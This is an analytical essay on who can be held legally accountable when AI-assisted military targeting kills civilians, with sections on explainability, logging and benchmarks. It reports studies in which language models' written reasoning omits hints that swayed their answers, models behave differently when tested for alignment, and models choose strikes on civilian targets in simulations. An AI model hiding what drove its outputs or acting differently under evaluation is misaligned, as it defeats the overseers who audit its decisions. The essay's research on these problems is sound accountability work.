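Courts decide whether anyone can prove that a particular person or state broke a particular rule, which is a narrower question than the philosophical one of who deserves blame for a wrongful death. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), and the criminal and civil law around it provide four ways to pursue a claim. Prosecutors can charge an individual with a war crime, or charge a commander over crimes by subordinates. Another state can hold the attacking state responsible, and victims can sue for compensation. Each type of claim requires different proof, so the opacity and speed of AI systems hinder some more than others.

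Suppose a decision-support system flags a three-storey building as a workshop where an armed group fills rocket motors. The building has a hot chimney, and lorries deliver heavy sacks before dawn. A major has eight minutes to decide, and she approves a strike. The building is actually a bakery with flats above it, and the strike kills 14 people. The major had read a report by testers who found, before the war, that about 3% of the buildings the system flagged as workshops were civilian.

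### Intent and knowledge

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian buildings. Article 30 requires prosecutors to prove both intent and knowledge for most crimes in the statute. A person intends a result if she means to cause it, or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". She has knowledge of a circumstance if she is aware that it exists.

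The major meant to destroy the building, but she did not know that it was civilian. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it removes the required state of mind, and the article does not add that the mistake must be reasonable. A sincere but careless belief therefore seems to be enough for an acquittal. In 2025 Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cited a 2008 ICC decision for the view that crimes of this kind require direct intent. ("AWS" stands for autonomous weapon systems.)

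The outcome could change if recklessness were enough, that is, if the major only had to know of a serious risk that the building was civilian and go ahead anyway. Courts have disagreed about this. In the 2003 trial judgment of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly, but it was interpreting a different text. ICC judges accepted a form of recklessness in 2007 and rejected it in 2009. In 2014 ICC appeals judges described the standard for foreseeing a result as "virtual certainty". National courts can use broader definitions.

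A 3% risk is far from virtual certainty, so on the stricter reading the major is not guilty. Her general is at greater legal risk. If he orders strikes on 200 buildings that the system has flagged, he should expect about six to be civilian. As with the misidentified lorries, he can be almost certain that some are, though he cannot say which. A prosecutor could argue that he knew civilian buildings would be among the targets in the ordinary course of events. The defence would answer that the crime concerns a particular attack, and that he thought each building was probably a workshop. It could add that human analysts make mistakes too, so the prosecutor's theory would make almost any long campaign criminal. No court seems to have settled the point.

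Opacity mostly helps the defence. If a human analyst had chosen the building, his notes might show that he doubted his source, and there might be evidence that the major had read them. The system leaves only a score, which gives her nothing specific to doubt. She knew the system was opaque, but that proves only that she accepted a risk, which is not enough to convict her unless the law accepts recklessness. The eight minutes also help her, because they make an honest mistake more believable and leave few messages for a prosecutor to find.

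Prosecutors could pursue the developers, but they would have to prove that the developers' work caused the deaths. Courts often ask whether the harm was foreseeable, and Bo warns that a black-box system may make this test impossible to apply. She also cites the legal scholar Paola Gaeta, who questions whether an attack that results from a system's failure is the user's act at all. Bo expects the law to move towards punishing people who fail to supervise systems or who ignore foreseeable risks. When she wrote, however, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

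### What a commander should have known

Article 28 covers commanders who did not order a crime. Prosecutors have to prove that forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime because he failed to control them properly. They must also prove that he knew about the crime, or should have known in the circumstances, and that he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or have it investigated.

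In the bakery case, if the major committed no crime because her mistake was sincere, the general has no subordinate's crime to answer for. If an autonomous weapon chose the building, there may not even be a subordinate, since a machine cannot commit a crime. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) is inconsistent on this point. It first calls command responsibility unworkable for machines that operate independently, but later recommends it for commanders who deploy systems with serious, foreseeable defects. The first position is closer to the text of Article 28. The second makes more sense as a claim about the commander's own fault in deploying the system, but prosecutors would then again have to prove his intent under Article 30.

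The knowledge requirement is a further obstacle. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) considers the argument that a commander who knows what a system can do "should have known" what it would do. It points out that the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges rejected a similar argument in the case against the Croatian general Tihomir Blaškić. The judges required information that actually put the commander on notice of crimes, and held that knowing of just any risk was not enough. The Rome Statute's wording is broader, so the argument may still work at the ICC, but Blaškić doesn't support it.

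Malik and colleagues add that a system acting at machine speed may produce no warning before the harm occurs, but reports from early strikes can still warn people about later ones. Suppose the general's force hits 40 buildings a day and takes three days to assess the damage from each strike. It will hit about 120 buildings before the first report of a dead baker arrives, whereas a force that hit two a day would have hit about six. Anyone who keeps approving strikes on hot chimneys after reading that report will find it much harder to plead an honest mistake. Somebody chose the fast tempo, and it allows more strikes before people have the knowledge that could make them guilty.

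### Holding the state responsible

A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches its obligations. Article 4 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, attributes the conduct of a state's own organs, including its army, to the state. The bakery strike was the army's conduct however the building came to be on the list, so neither opacity nor speed makes attribution harder. The Lieber Institute article describes attribution as difficult when an autonomous system acts unpredictably and without specific human direction. Malik and colleagues answer this convincingly by distinguishing Article 4 from Article 8, which covers private groups acting under a state's direction or control. The test for control under Article 8 is strict. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice found that financing,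 organising and equipping a rebel force, and even selecting its targets, did not meet that test.

Proving a breach is harder. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake violates the ban on attacking civilians. If it does not, the claimant has to prove that the state took too little care. Kuwali suggests in *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* that the answer may depend on whether the state had reviewed the weapon, supervised it and kept its use within predictable limits. The evidence for this is in the attacking state's files. This is often what Müller calls shallow opacity, because the state could explain more than it chooses to. The bereaved families also cannot take the case to the International Court of Justice themselves. Their government would have to do so, and both states would need to have accepted the court's jurisdiction.

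### Suing for compensation

The families could try to sue, but the attacking state's immunity in foreign courts will probably stop them. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting its courts hear claims over Nazi war crimes. The attacking state's own law may also bar their claims. American law, for example, excludes claims arising from the combatant activities of US forces in wartime.

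In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court ruled that military contractors are not liable for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers known to the contractor but not to the government. It is unclear how the first condition applies to a learning system, since nobody specifies the weights. An official who approves a requirement such as "97% correct on the test set" has approved a result rather than a design. The third condition is easier to apply, and it gives developers a reason to report known errors, such as a classifier confusing ovens with rocket workshops.

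A lawsuit also depends on evidence, and the system's architecture and training data may be classified, according to the Lieber Institute article. If the families have to prove negligence, a court would ask what a careful person could have done in eight minutes. The speed of the decision would not matter if the state had to pay regardless of fault.

Rebecca Crootof has proposed such a rule under the name "war torts". In 2016 she argued that states should pay for serious wrongs caused by autonomous weapons, even when no individual is criminally guilty. In 2022 she extended the idea to harm that any act of war causes to civilians, whether or not the act was lawful. If states had to pay only for machine errors, they could save money by having a person approve each strike without really checking it, and the broader version avoids that incentive.

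States already kill civilians lawfully without owing their families anything, and war torts would leave the criminal law in place. These facts weaken the objection that war torts put a price on civilian deaths and that a rich state might treat the payments as permission to kill. A more serious problem is that the states with the most to pay would have to agree to the scheme. Claimants would still have to prove whose bomb it was, which can be difficult when both sides are firing. If a payment requires no finding of fault, the baker's family may receive it without learning why he died. War torts would establish liability, but families who want answerability would need something more, such as a duty to publish what went wrong.

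### What a force can feasibly check

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, contains the main rules on taking care in attacks. Under Article 57, those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm. They must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military, and give civilians effective warning when circumstances permit. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

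When Britain ratified the protocol, it defined feasible as "practicable or practically possible, taking into account all circumstances ruling at the time", including military considerations. Courts judge a commander's decision by what he or she could have known at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He had feared a Soviet pursuit that never came, but the judges assessed his decision by the situation as it had appeared to him.

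Faster software could make this duty stricter. If a program can search a week of drone video in seconds, it is feasible to check whether people leave the building carrying bread. But a force can also use the time it saves to attack more targets. A second look may not have been feasible if the major had eight minutes because a rocket team was about to fire. That is less clear if the limit existed because headquarters wanted 40 strikes a day. Article 57 does not specify whether she may consider a deadline her own side imposed when judging what is feasible. But the duty also binds those who plan attacks, so a court could ask whether headquarters left enough time for verification. Headquarters might reply that a high tempo was a military consideration because it would shorten the war. This argument has merit, but it would need evidence that the tempo had that effect.

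A faster tempo may also gradually change what counts as reasonable. Lawyers often ask what a reasonable commander would have done in the same position. If most commanders come to approve strikes within minutes based on a score, the major's conduct will look normal. Bo cites Klaudia Klonowska's argument that the design of targeting software affects how reasonable a decision is. Bo also refers to her own work with Jessica Dorsey on how speed and scale put compliance with the law at risk.

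Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon clash raises key question* quotes the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 9, 2026, which says "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means that a system does what people intend. The strategy cannot change what the law of war requires. An officer on trial might cite it to prove that her superiors expected haste, but it would be equally good evidence of their own role in setting the pace.

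### Reviewing a weapon before use

Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. This review takes place long before anyone has to make a decision in eight minutes. Reviewers could examine how the system performs on ovens and kilns, and limit its use to areas where few people live.

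The rule has gaps for learning systems. Software that only recommends targets may not count as a weapon or a means of warfare, so a state might decide that it needs no review. The article also does not define how much retraining makes a system new. Bo adds that states have not agreed on an error rate that would make a weapon unlawful. Even with an agreed rate, results from a test sample may not hold on a battlefield. States do not have to publish their reviews, and Malik and colleagues report that none has disclosed a review of an AI-driven cyber tool. The Pentagon's strategy increases the pressure on reviewers because it requires leading AI models to be deployed within 30 days of their public release, according to Invezz.

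A review still matters for fault because it creates a dated record of what the state knew. If the reviewers saw the 3% figure and approved the system for crowded districts, a claimant can point to that decision. Bo mentions that Gaeta has raised the possibility that reviewers could be criminally responsible for their own serious failures.

### Are autonomous weapons a special case?

Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard that human soldiers do not meet. A soldier commits no war crime if he attacks a vehicle he sincerely believes is an enemy tank, or if his normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller therefore thinks an accountability gap matters only if it is "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers". He expects it to be smaller, because machines lack many of the biases and emotions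 that distort human targeting, and so should misidentify fewer targets.

The bakery case supports his legal point. If a tired analyst had picked out the building from the same pictures, the major would have the same defence.

In her reply, Bo accepts that the law already holds no one responsible for many deaths, but she denies that this is inevitable. She thinks the word "mistake" often hides failures in how a force chooses its targets. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe a strike after which the person who prepared the target can blame the commander for demanding an unrealistic casualty estimate, and the commander can blame the intelligence. AI adds more people they can blame.

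Bo also rejects the comparison between humans and machines, because most military AI works with people. People label the data and decide which patterns count as suspicious, and the software's output then influences what other people decide. Nobody has good statistics on how often human targeting goes wrong, so there is no benchmark for the machines. A system that recognises objects well may still fail to recognise that a fighter is surrendering or is too badly wounded to fight.

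The lack of statistics is as much a problem for predictions that AI will make the gap larger as it is for Heller's prediction. Bo gives reasons to change the law for human and machine errors alike, many of which Heller could accept, but she does not refute his point about honest mistakes. Her evidence from aviation shows that pilots remained responsible for accidents as automation took over more of the flying. If courts treat soldiers in the same way, the major may take the blame for a system that she did not design, while the people who set her deadline escape it.

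### Authorisation first, harm later

Malik and colleagues describe another difficulty, which they call temporal displacement. An autonomous system may cause harm some time after a commander authorises it, so she can deny having known what it would do. They write about cyber weapons, and one of their cases is NotPetya, Russian malware that spread by itself from Ukraine in 2017 and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020, but no public record identifies who authorised the malware to spread beyond Ukraine.

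Weapons that act after a delay are not new, and a naval mine may sink a ship months after a crew has laid it. But a mine responds to a simple trigger, while a weapon with a learned classifier may respond to features that nobody anticipated. Suppose a major launches an autonomous weapon to patrol a district for a week, and it destroys a bakery on the sixth day. Criminal liability normally depends on a person's state of mind when she acted, so a prosecutor would have to prove what the major knew on the first day about a building she had perhaps never seen. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I also requires people to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, which they cannot do if nobody is watching. A commander who launches a weapon that she cannot recall has given up this precaution in advance, and needs a reason for doing so.

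Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising such a system for an offensive cyber operation that could affect civilian infrastructure. The committee would learn the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects, and could question the people who had reviewed the plan. Malik and colleagues examined six oversight bodies and found that at most one could lawfully receive this notification today. They say they know of no direct test of whether questioning would prevent governments from complying only on paper.

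A single air strike happens too fast for this procedure, but the procedure might work for the decision to adopt a targeting system or to begin a campaign with it. The notification would record what officials knew before they had any reason to adjust their story, and this record would matter most to a later investigation.

### What governments accept

Britain has told the UN that there is "no gap in the application of IHL" to autonomy in weapons, because existing law covers all technologies. Principles into Practice's *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, a training tool developed with the British defence laboratory Dstl, quotes this statement. The same page asks project teams how they will avoid "responsibility gaps" in systems with many components and suppliers. These positions are compatible because a rule can apply to a strike even when nobody can prove who broke it. Vincent Boulanin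 of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute similarly told Invezz that legal responsibility still exists, but that opacity and the number of people involved make it hard to trace.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not always mean a person in the loop. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Certain supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too sudden or numerous for people to handle are exempt from this review, so the exemption covers some of the cases in which speed matters most. Those who authorise or operate autonomous weapons must still use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

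In July 2026 Tan was still calling for an update to the Pentagon's definitions, and there was no public sign of a replacement directive by early December. But the January strategy created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, according to Invezz. The directive is departmental policy, so the board might be able to waive parts of it.

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 they instructed a group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, to formulate elements of a possible agreement, starting in 2024. In December 2025 the group's *Rolling text* (2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The system that recommended striking the bakery would fall outside this description, because the major approved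 the strike.

By early September 2026, more than 70 states supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). On September 5, all 128 parties agreed on a text (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Türkiye said for the record that it understood the text to create no new legal obligations, according to a UN transcript. The campaign group Human Rights Watch thought the text understated the progress of the talks but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

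States did not agree to negotiate a binding protocol. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the November conference from the viewpoint of a treaty supporter. A clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Over the last days, its supporters weakened their proposal, first to a "framework protocol" and later to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate". Early on November 21, states replaced it with "elaborate" and removed a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is undecided. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition.

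A treaty with binding rules on human control could have given prosecutors and claimants a specific duty to cite. Without one, they have to rely on general terms such as "feasible".

### The developer's share

Kuwali supports a "chain of responsibility" in which designers are responsible for defects and inadequate safeguards, commanders for deploying a system without proper supervision, and states for failing to regulate it. This raises the question of whether a developer should also have a say in how a military uses its product. The AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon have fought over this in court.

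Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The contract prohibited the use of Anthropic's model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts, and in February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. The company refused. In March Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) takes most of this chronology from the appeals court's opinion.

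The Pentagon wanted access to Anthropic's AI for all lawful purposes. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) supports the Pentagon's argument that a military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. There is also a democratic case for this view, since voters can remove a government but not a company's board. Anthropic argued that the supply chain risk designation was arbitrary and unconstitutional, and that the government was retaliating against it for refusing unrestricted military use.

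Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two separate legal powers. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for the company. She found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its criticism and had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage its model, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026). Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain.

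Anthropic said after the appeals ruling that it was considering further review, and the panel delayed the ruling's effect, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Both rulings appear to stand as of early December 2026.

These rulings concern procurement and retaliation, so they do not settle who would answer for a wrongful strike, but the contract terms would matter if one happened. Under "any lawful use", the military decides what to do with the model, and officials would find it hard to blame the developer for a use it had tried to forbid. The developer would still be answerable for what it knew about the model's weaknesses and whether it had disclosed them. If it refuses a use and explains that it doubts the model's reliability, officials who go ahead can hardly claim they were not warned.

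## Technical tests of whether a decision can be explained afterwards

Claims about who had a warning, or who should have known better, depend on reconstructing the decision. Suppose an investigator examines the bakery strike a year later. She wants to know what information went into the targeting software, what came out, and why.

Ordinary records can show the software's inputs and outputs. For example, they might show that it received a thermal image from 4.40 that morning, data on a month of lorry movements and a five-year-old map, and that it returned the label "rocket workshop" with a score of 0.90. A force can keep such records however opaque the software is. Opacity only makes it harder to explain why these inputs led to that score. If nobody can say which map the software used, the cause is poor record-keeping rather than opacity.

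The investigator can often establish who was at fault without knowing why the network gave its score. If the map was older than the bakery, whoever supplied it bears some responsibility, however the network used it. She needs the reason mainly when the score was wrong even though the inputs were sound and the people were careful, or when she has to judge whether the error will happen again. Engineers have tried to explain outputs by highlighting the parts of an input that mattered, having a language model write out its reasoning, and examining a network's internal activity.

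### Highlighting what mattered

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a number for its contribution to the output. In the simplest method, an engineer removes one part and runs the software again. The importance of part *S* is *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *S*), where *f*(*x*) is the score for the whole input and *f*(*x* without *S*) is the score after *S* is removed. If blanking out the hot chimney lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.35, the chimney has an importance of 0.55.

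This method fails when either of two parts is enough on its own. Suppose the score would be 0.90 with the chimney, the lorries or both, and 0.10 with neither. Removing just one changes nothing, so each gets an importance of zero, even though removing both would lower the score by 0.80. SHAP, a popular method that uses a solution from game theory, adds the parts in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the score. Whichever of the two is added first contributes 0.80 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets 0.40, half the difference. Twenty parts have more than a million combinations, so in practice the software tries only a sample.

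Gradient methods leave the image intact and calculate how much the score would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter. They display the results as a heat map over the image.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it reflects what the model does, rather than what a person would do with the same input. A heat map that highlights a chimney may convince people simply because they would look at the chimney themselves. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work in which some explanation methods were insensitive to a model's weights, so they might produce much the same map for an untrained network. In another test, engineers removed the highlighted features and retrained the model, and several methods did little better than a random ranking of features.

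Faithfulness is also hard to measure. A common test deletes the parts of a picture that a map ranks highest and checks whether the model's score drops. But the score may drop only because a picture with parts missing is unlike anything in the training data. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), researchers devised a deliberately wrong map that outperformed leading methods on the existing tests.

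In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) test explanation methods on data built so that the right answer is known. For images, they trained a network to sort silhouettes of cartoon birds into 47 classes. They measured the true importance of a part, such as a wing or beak, by removing it and recording the change in the network's output, then compared the result with the importance that six methods assigned to that part. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best methods averaged 0.38. Methods did better on simple tables with three numbers per row, where one gradient method reached 0.98, though LIME, another popular method, scored 0.56. On sequences of measurements over time, the best score was 0.52, and a version of SHAP scored 0.007.

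The image scores also varied so much that the standard deviation for the best methods, 0.43, was larger than the average. This suggests that their explanations were good for some pictures and nearly worthless for others. An investigator with a single picture of a bakery could not tell whether its explanation was a good one. Bird silhouettes are very different from thermal images, and the SHAP test on images used only 25 samples per picture, so more computing might have improved its result. Still, the test gives little reason to treat a heat map as evidence of why a network made a particular error.

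### Reasoning in words

A language model can write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. An officer or a judge could read this text far more easily than a heat map, but it may leave out whatever changed the answer.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models with public weights 498 multiple-choice questions, each with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. The share of cases in which it did ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Chen and colleagues had earlier found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

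Hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with its user appeared in its reasoning only 53.9% of the time. In targeting, an analyst's remark that "we believe this is a workshop" may sway the model, even though its written reasoning mentions only a chimney and lorries. A log of the analyst's exact words would still reveal the influence.

Using a keyword search, Young also found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning that models wrote before answering, but in only 28.6% of the answers that users normally read. A force that saves only the final answer may therefore discard the more informative text. The exact percentages are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young cites other researchers who argue that written reasoning can help people monitor a model even when the reasoning is incomplete.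 An inquiry could likewise use it as a source of leads to check against the inputs.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers study the activity between a network's input and its output. One of their tools, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that breaks this activity into thousands of "features", some of which match ideas people recognise. Ideally, an investigator could learn that a "fuel storage" feature was the main reason for the bakery's score. Researchers check such a claim by steering, which means strengthening or weakening the feature to see whether the output changes as expected.

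*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's ratings of 116 features with the effects of steering them. The ratings tracked the size of the effects only weakly, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. They were almost useless for predicting whether a feature pushed the output up or down. A much simpler measure, the weights of a linear classifier, predicted this better, with a correlation of 0.41. This is one test of one pairing of methods, and interpretability research is moving quickly. But an inquiry cannot explain why the software picked the bakery unless it can establish whether the lorries raised or lowered the score.

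Developers could instead build models that are easier to explain from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires an explanation to predict what happens when someone changes the input, and requires the model to have been trained on such changes. Gradient methods fail these requirements because the effect of a tiny change does not reveal the effect of a large one. Methods that remove parts of the input fail because the model never trained on inputs with those parts missing. A defence ministry that wanted such a model would have to ask for it before buying, since nobody can add that training after a strike.

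### Language models in simulated wars

Testers can measure how a system behaves even if they cannot explain its behaviour. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each run, a single model played six countries for 14 turns, choosing three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. The list included diplomacy and strikes on airbases, power stations, hospitals and refugee camps. No person had to approve the model's choices.

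At least one strike on a civilian target occurred in 16.7% of the Gemini runs, about a third of the GPT-4o runs and 66.7% of the Llama runs. Drinkall also assigned each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on past attacks. The average for the chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

A run contained about 250 choices, so strikes on civilian targets were rare even for Llama, which averaged 3.47 per run. The strikes were also clustered. Gemini averaged 0.90 per run, but all 27 of its strikes occurred in five of its 30 runs. A tester who watched only ten of the other 25 runs would have seen no strikes on civilian targets.

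The design has some weaknesses as a test of legal judgement. The menu labelled every target, so the design did not test whether a model could tell a bakery from a workshop. Drinkall counted any strike on a commercial airport as a breach, although an airport can become a lawful target if an army uses it. The models were ordinary commercial ones, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

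There appears to be no rerun of this simulation on 2026 models. The nearest equivalent is *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. Military lawyers wrote checklists for the legal constraints in each scenario, and three language models applied them by majority vote. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with 92.0% of the constraints, GPT-5.4 Pro with 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 85.0%. The lowest result was 31.0%, for Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. The three judging models were also among the nine tested, which may have raised their scores.

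The tasks differ too much to tell whether models improved after Drinkall's study, but the results do show how much the choice of model matters, and even the choice of file format. Engineers compress models to fit small devices by storing each weight in fewer bits. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B from 16 bits per weight to 4, its compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. A ministry that tests the full model and fields the compressed one has in effect tested a different system. Even after compression, the small models took 17 to 20 seconds per decision, against a limit of five.

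Li and colleagues also found that models broke the law less often when they reasoned at length before answering. This is compatible with Young's results, because reasoning can improve an answer without fully explaining how the model reached it.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026) presents another benchmark, based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and American military ethics regulations. All such tests rely on models behaving the same way in use as they do when tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) gives reason to doubt that they do.

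Repeated runs of a language model can also give different answers. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) gave five models the same crisis several times at their default settings, and their recommendations differed in substance as well as wording. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a later study by Payne and Alloui-Cros that seems to point the other way. It found strikingly consistent styles across nearly 32,000 decisions in strategic games, with Gemini models ruthless and OpenAI's cooperative. Both findings can be true, since a model may have a stable tendency while its individual answers vary, but the individual answer is what matters to the people a decision affects.

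### From an average to one building

A low error rate on each image can still produce a high error rate on a task that uses many images. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, describe a system that inspects large items by dividing each one into as many as 30 images. If it is right about 95% of images, the chance of at least one error in an item with 30 images is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%, assuming that the errors are independent. A commander who is told that a system is 95% accurate needs to ask whether that figure applies to each image or to the whole item.

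More testing helps only up to a point. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to tossing a coin. Thousands of tosses can establish that heads comes up half the time, but they can't show how the next one will land. The comparison is slightly too pessimistic for the bakery, because the facts about the building are already fixed. Someone could learn more about them from a drone or an informant, but not from more testing on other buildings.

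Probasco and colleagues add that a model trained to spot flooded buildings in pictures of Houston may fail in Germany or Russia, so the test cases also have to resemble the real ones. Testers could give the major a more relevant figure, such as the error rate for small urban buildings with hot chimneys, but they would have fewer examples to base it on. If they had 20 such buildings and the software got all of them right, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

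So a commander can use a test average to decide how much checking a type of recommendation deserves. Afterwards, an investigator can use it to help judge whether relying on the software was reasonable, but not to establish what went wrong at the bakery.

### The record an inquiry would need

Most of what the investigator wants is cheap to store if somebody decides to do so in advance.

| What to keep | What it could settle about the bakery |
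|---|---|
| The exact model version, with its weights, compression and settings | Whether an update had introduced the error, and whether testers had examined this version |
| The input data, with their sources and dates | Whether the map was older than the bakery |
| The prompt or query, word for word | Whether an analyst asked "what is this building?" or "confirm that this is a workshop" |
| The full output, including lower-ranked answers and any written reasoning | Whether "bakery" came a close second |
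| The confidence score, and test results showing what such scores mean | Whether buildings with a score of 0.90 were workshops nine times out of ten |
| What appeared on the major's screen, and for how long | Whether she could have seen the second answer, and had time to read it |
| What she did next | Whether she asked for another image |

The last two rows concern people and may matter most for blame. A log can prove that an image was open for only four seconds, though not that the major looked at it. The log should also include any warnings from colleagues, such as the analyst's note that reportedly went unnoticed before the strike at Minab in Iran. It should include the recommendations the major rejected too, because an officer who approved all 300 recommendations was probably checking less carefully than one who approved 200 of them.

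A unit that keeps its own log can alter it, so a separate body should hold a copy with reliable time stamps. Forces may object that such files would be valuable to an enemy. They should still keep the files, but classify them and restrict access because of that risk.

### Replaying the decision

With the right model version and inputs, an investigator can run the decision again, then swap in a current map or edit the lorries out of the image and see whether the score changes. The edited image may produce an unreliable score, as edited images do in tests of heat maps, but the software was built to handle newer maps. If the score drops from 0.90 to 0.20 with the new map, she knows that the high score depended on the old one, even if she doesn't understand the network's weights.

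Retraining can make it impossible to test the version that made the decision. The ICRC notes that developers can update learning systems continuously during use. If they overwrite the old weights, the investigator can test only the new version. That version may recognise the bakery at once, but this does not show what the old one did, or why. Software that rewrites itself during use might leave no saved version at all, but Stadelmann and colleagues say they know of no deployed system that learns continually, so each version is normally a file that someone can keep.

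Commercial software can be harder to test afterwards, because the supplier may hold the only copy of the model and retire it when a new one comes out. *Through a Glass, Darkly* observes that off-the-shelf technology already makes it harder for governments to keep their commitments that commanders will understand their AI systems. A contract could require the supplier to preserve every version that a force has used. The supplier would need to keep them for a long time, since the Rome Statute sets no time limit on prosecutions.

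Random sampling can also make a decision hard to reproduce. An image classifier with fixed weights gives the same score for the same image, apart from tiny rounding differences between chips, but a language model usually picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. If it gives "strike" a probability of 0.6 and "wait" 0.4, a rerun may well produce the opposite advice. Engineers can make the sampling repeatable by saving the random seed, the number used to start the random number generator. They can also turn sampling off, though on shared servers small differences in arithmetic may still change a word and everything that follows it.

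Without the random seed, the investigator can run the model 1,000 times and count how often it recommends a strike. If it does so in 30 runs, she learns that the major received rare advice, and that one more run might have shown it was unreliable. She will find no reason beyond chance why the major received that advice. But somebody chose to let a randomly varying output influence a decision about an air strike, and that person can explain why.

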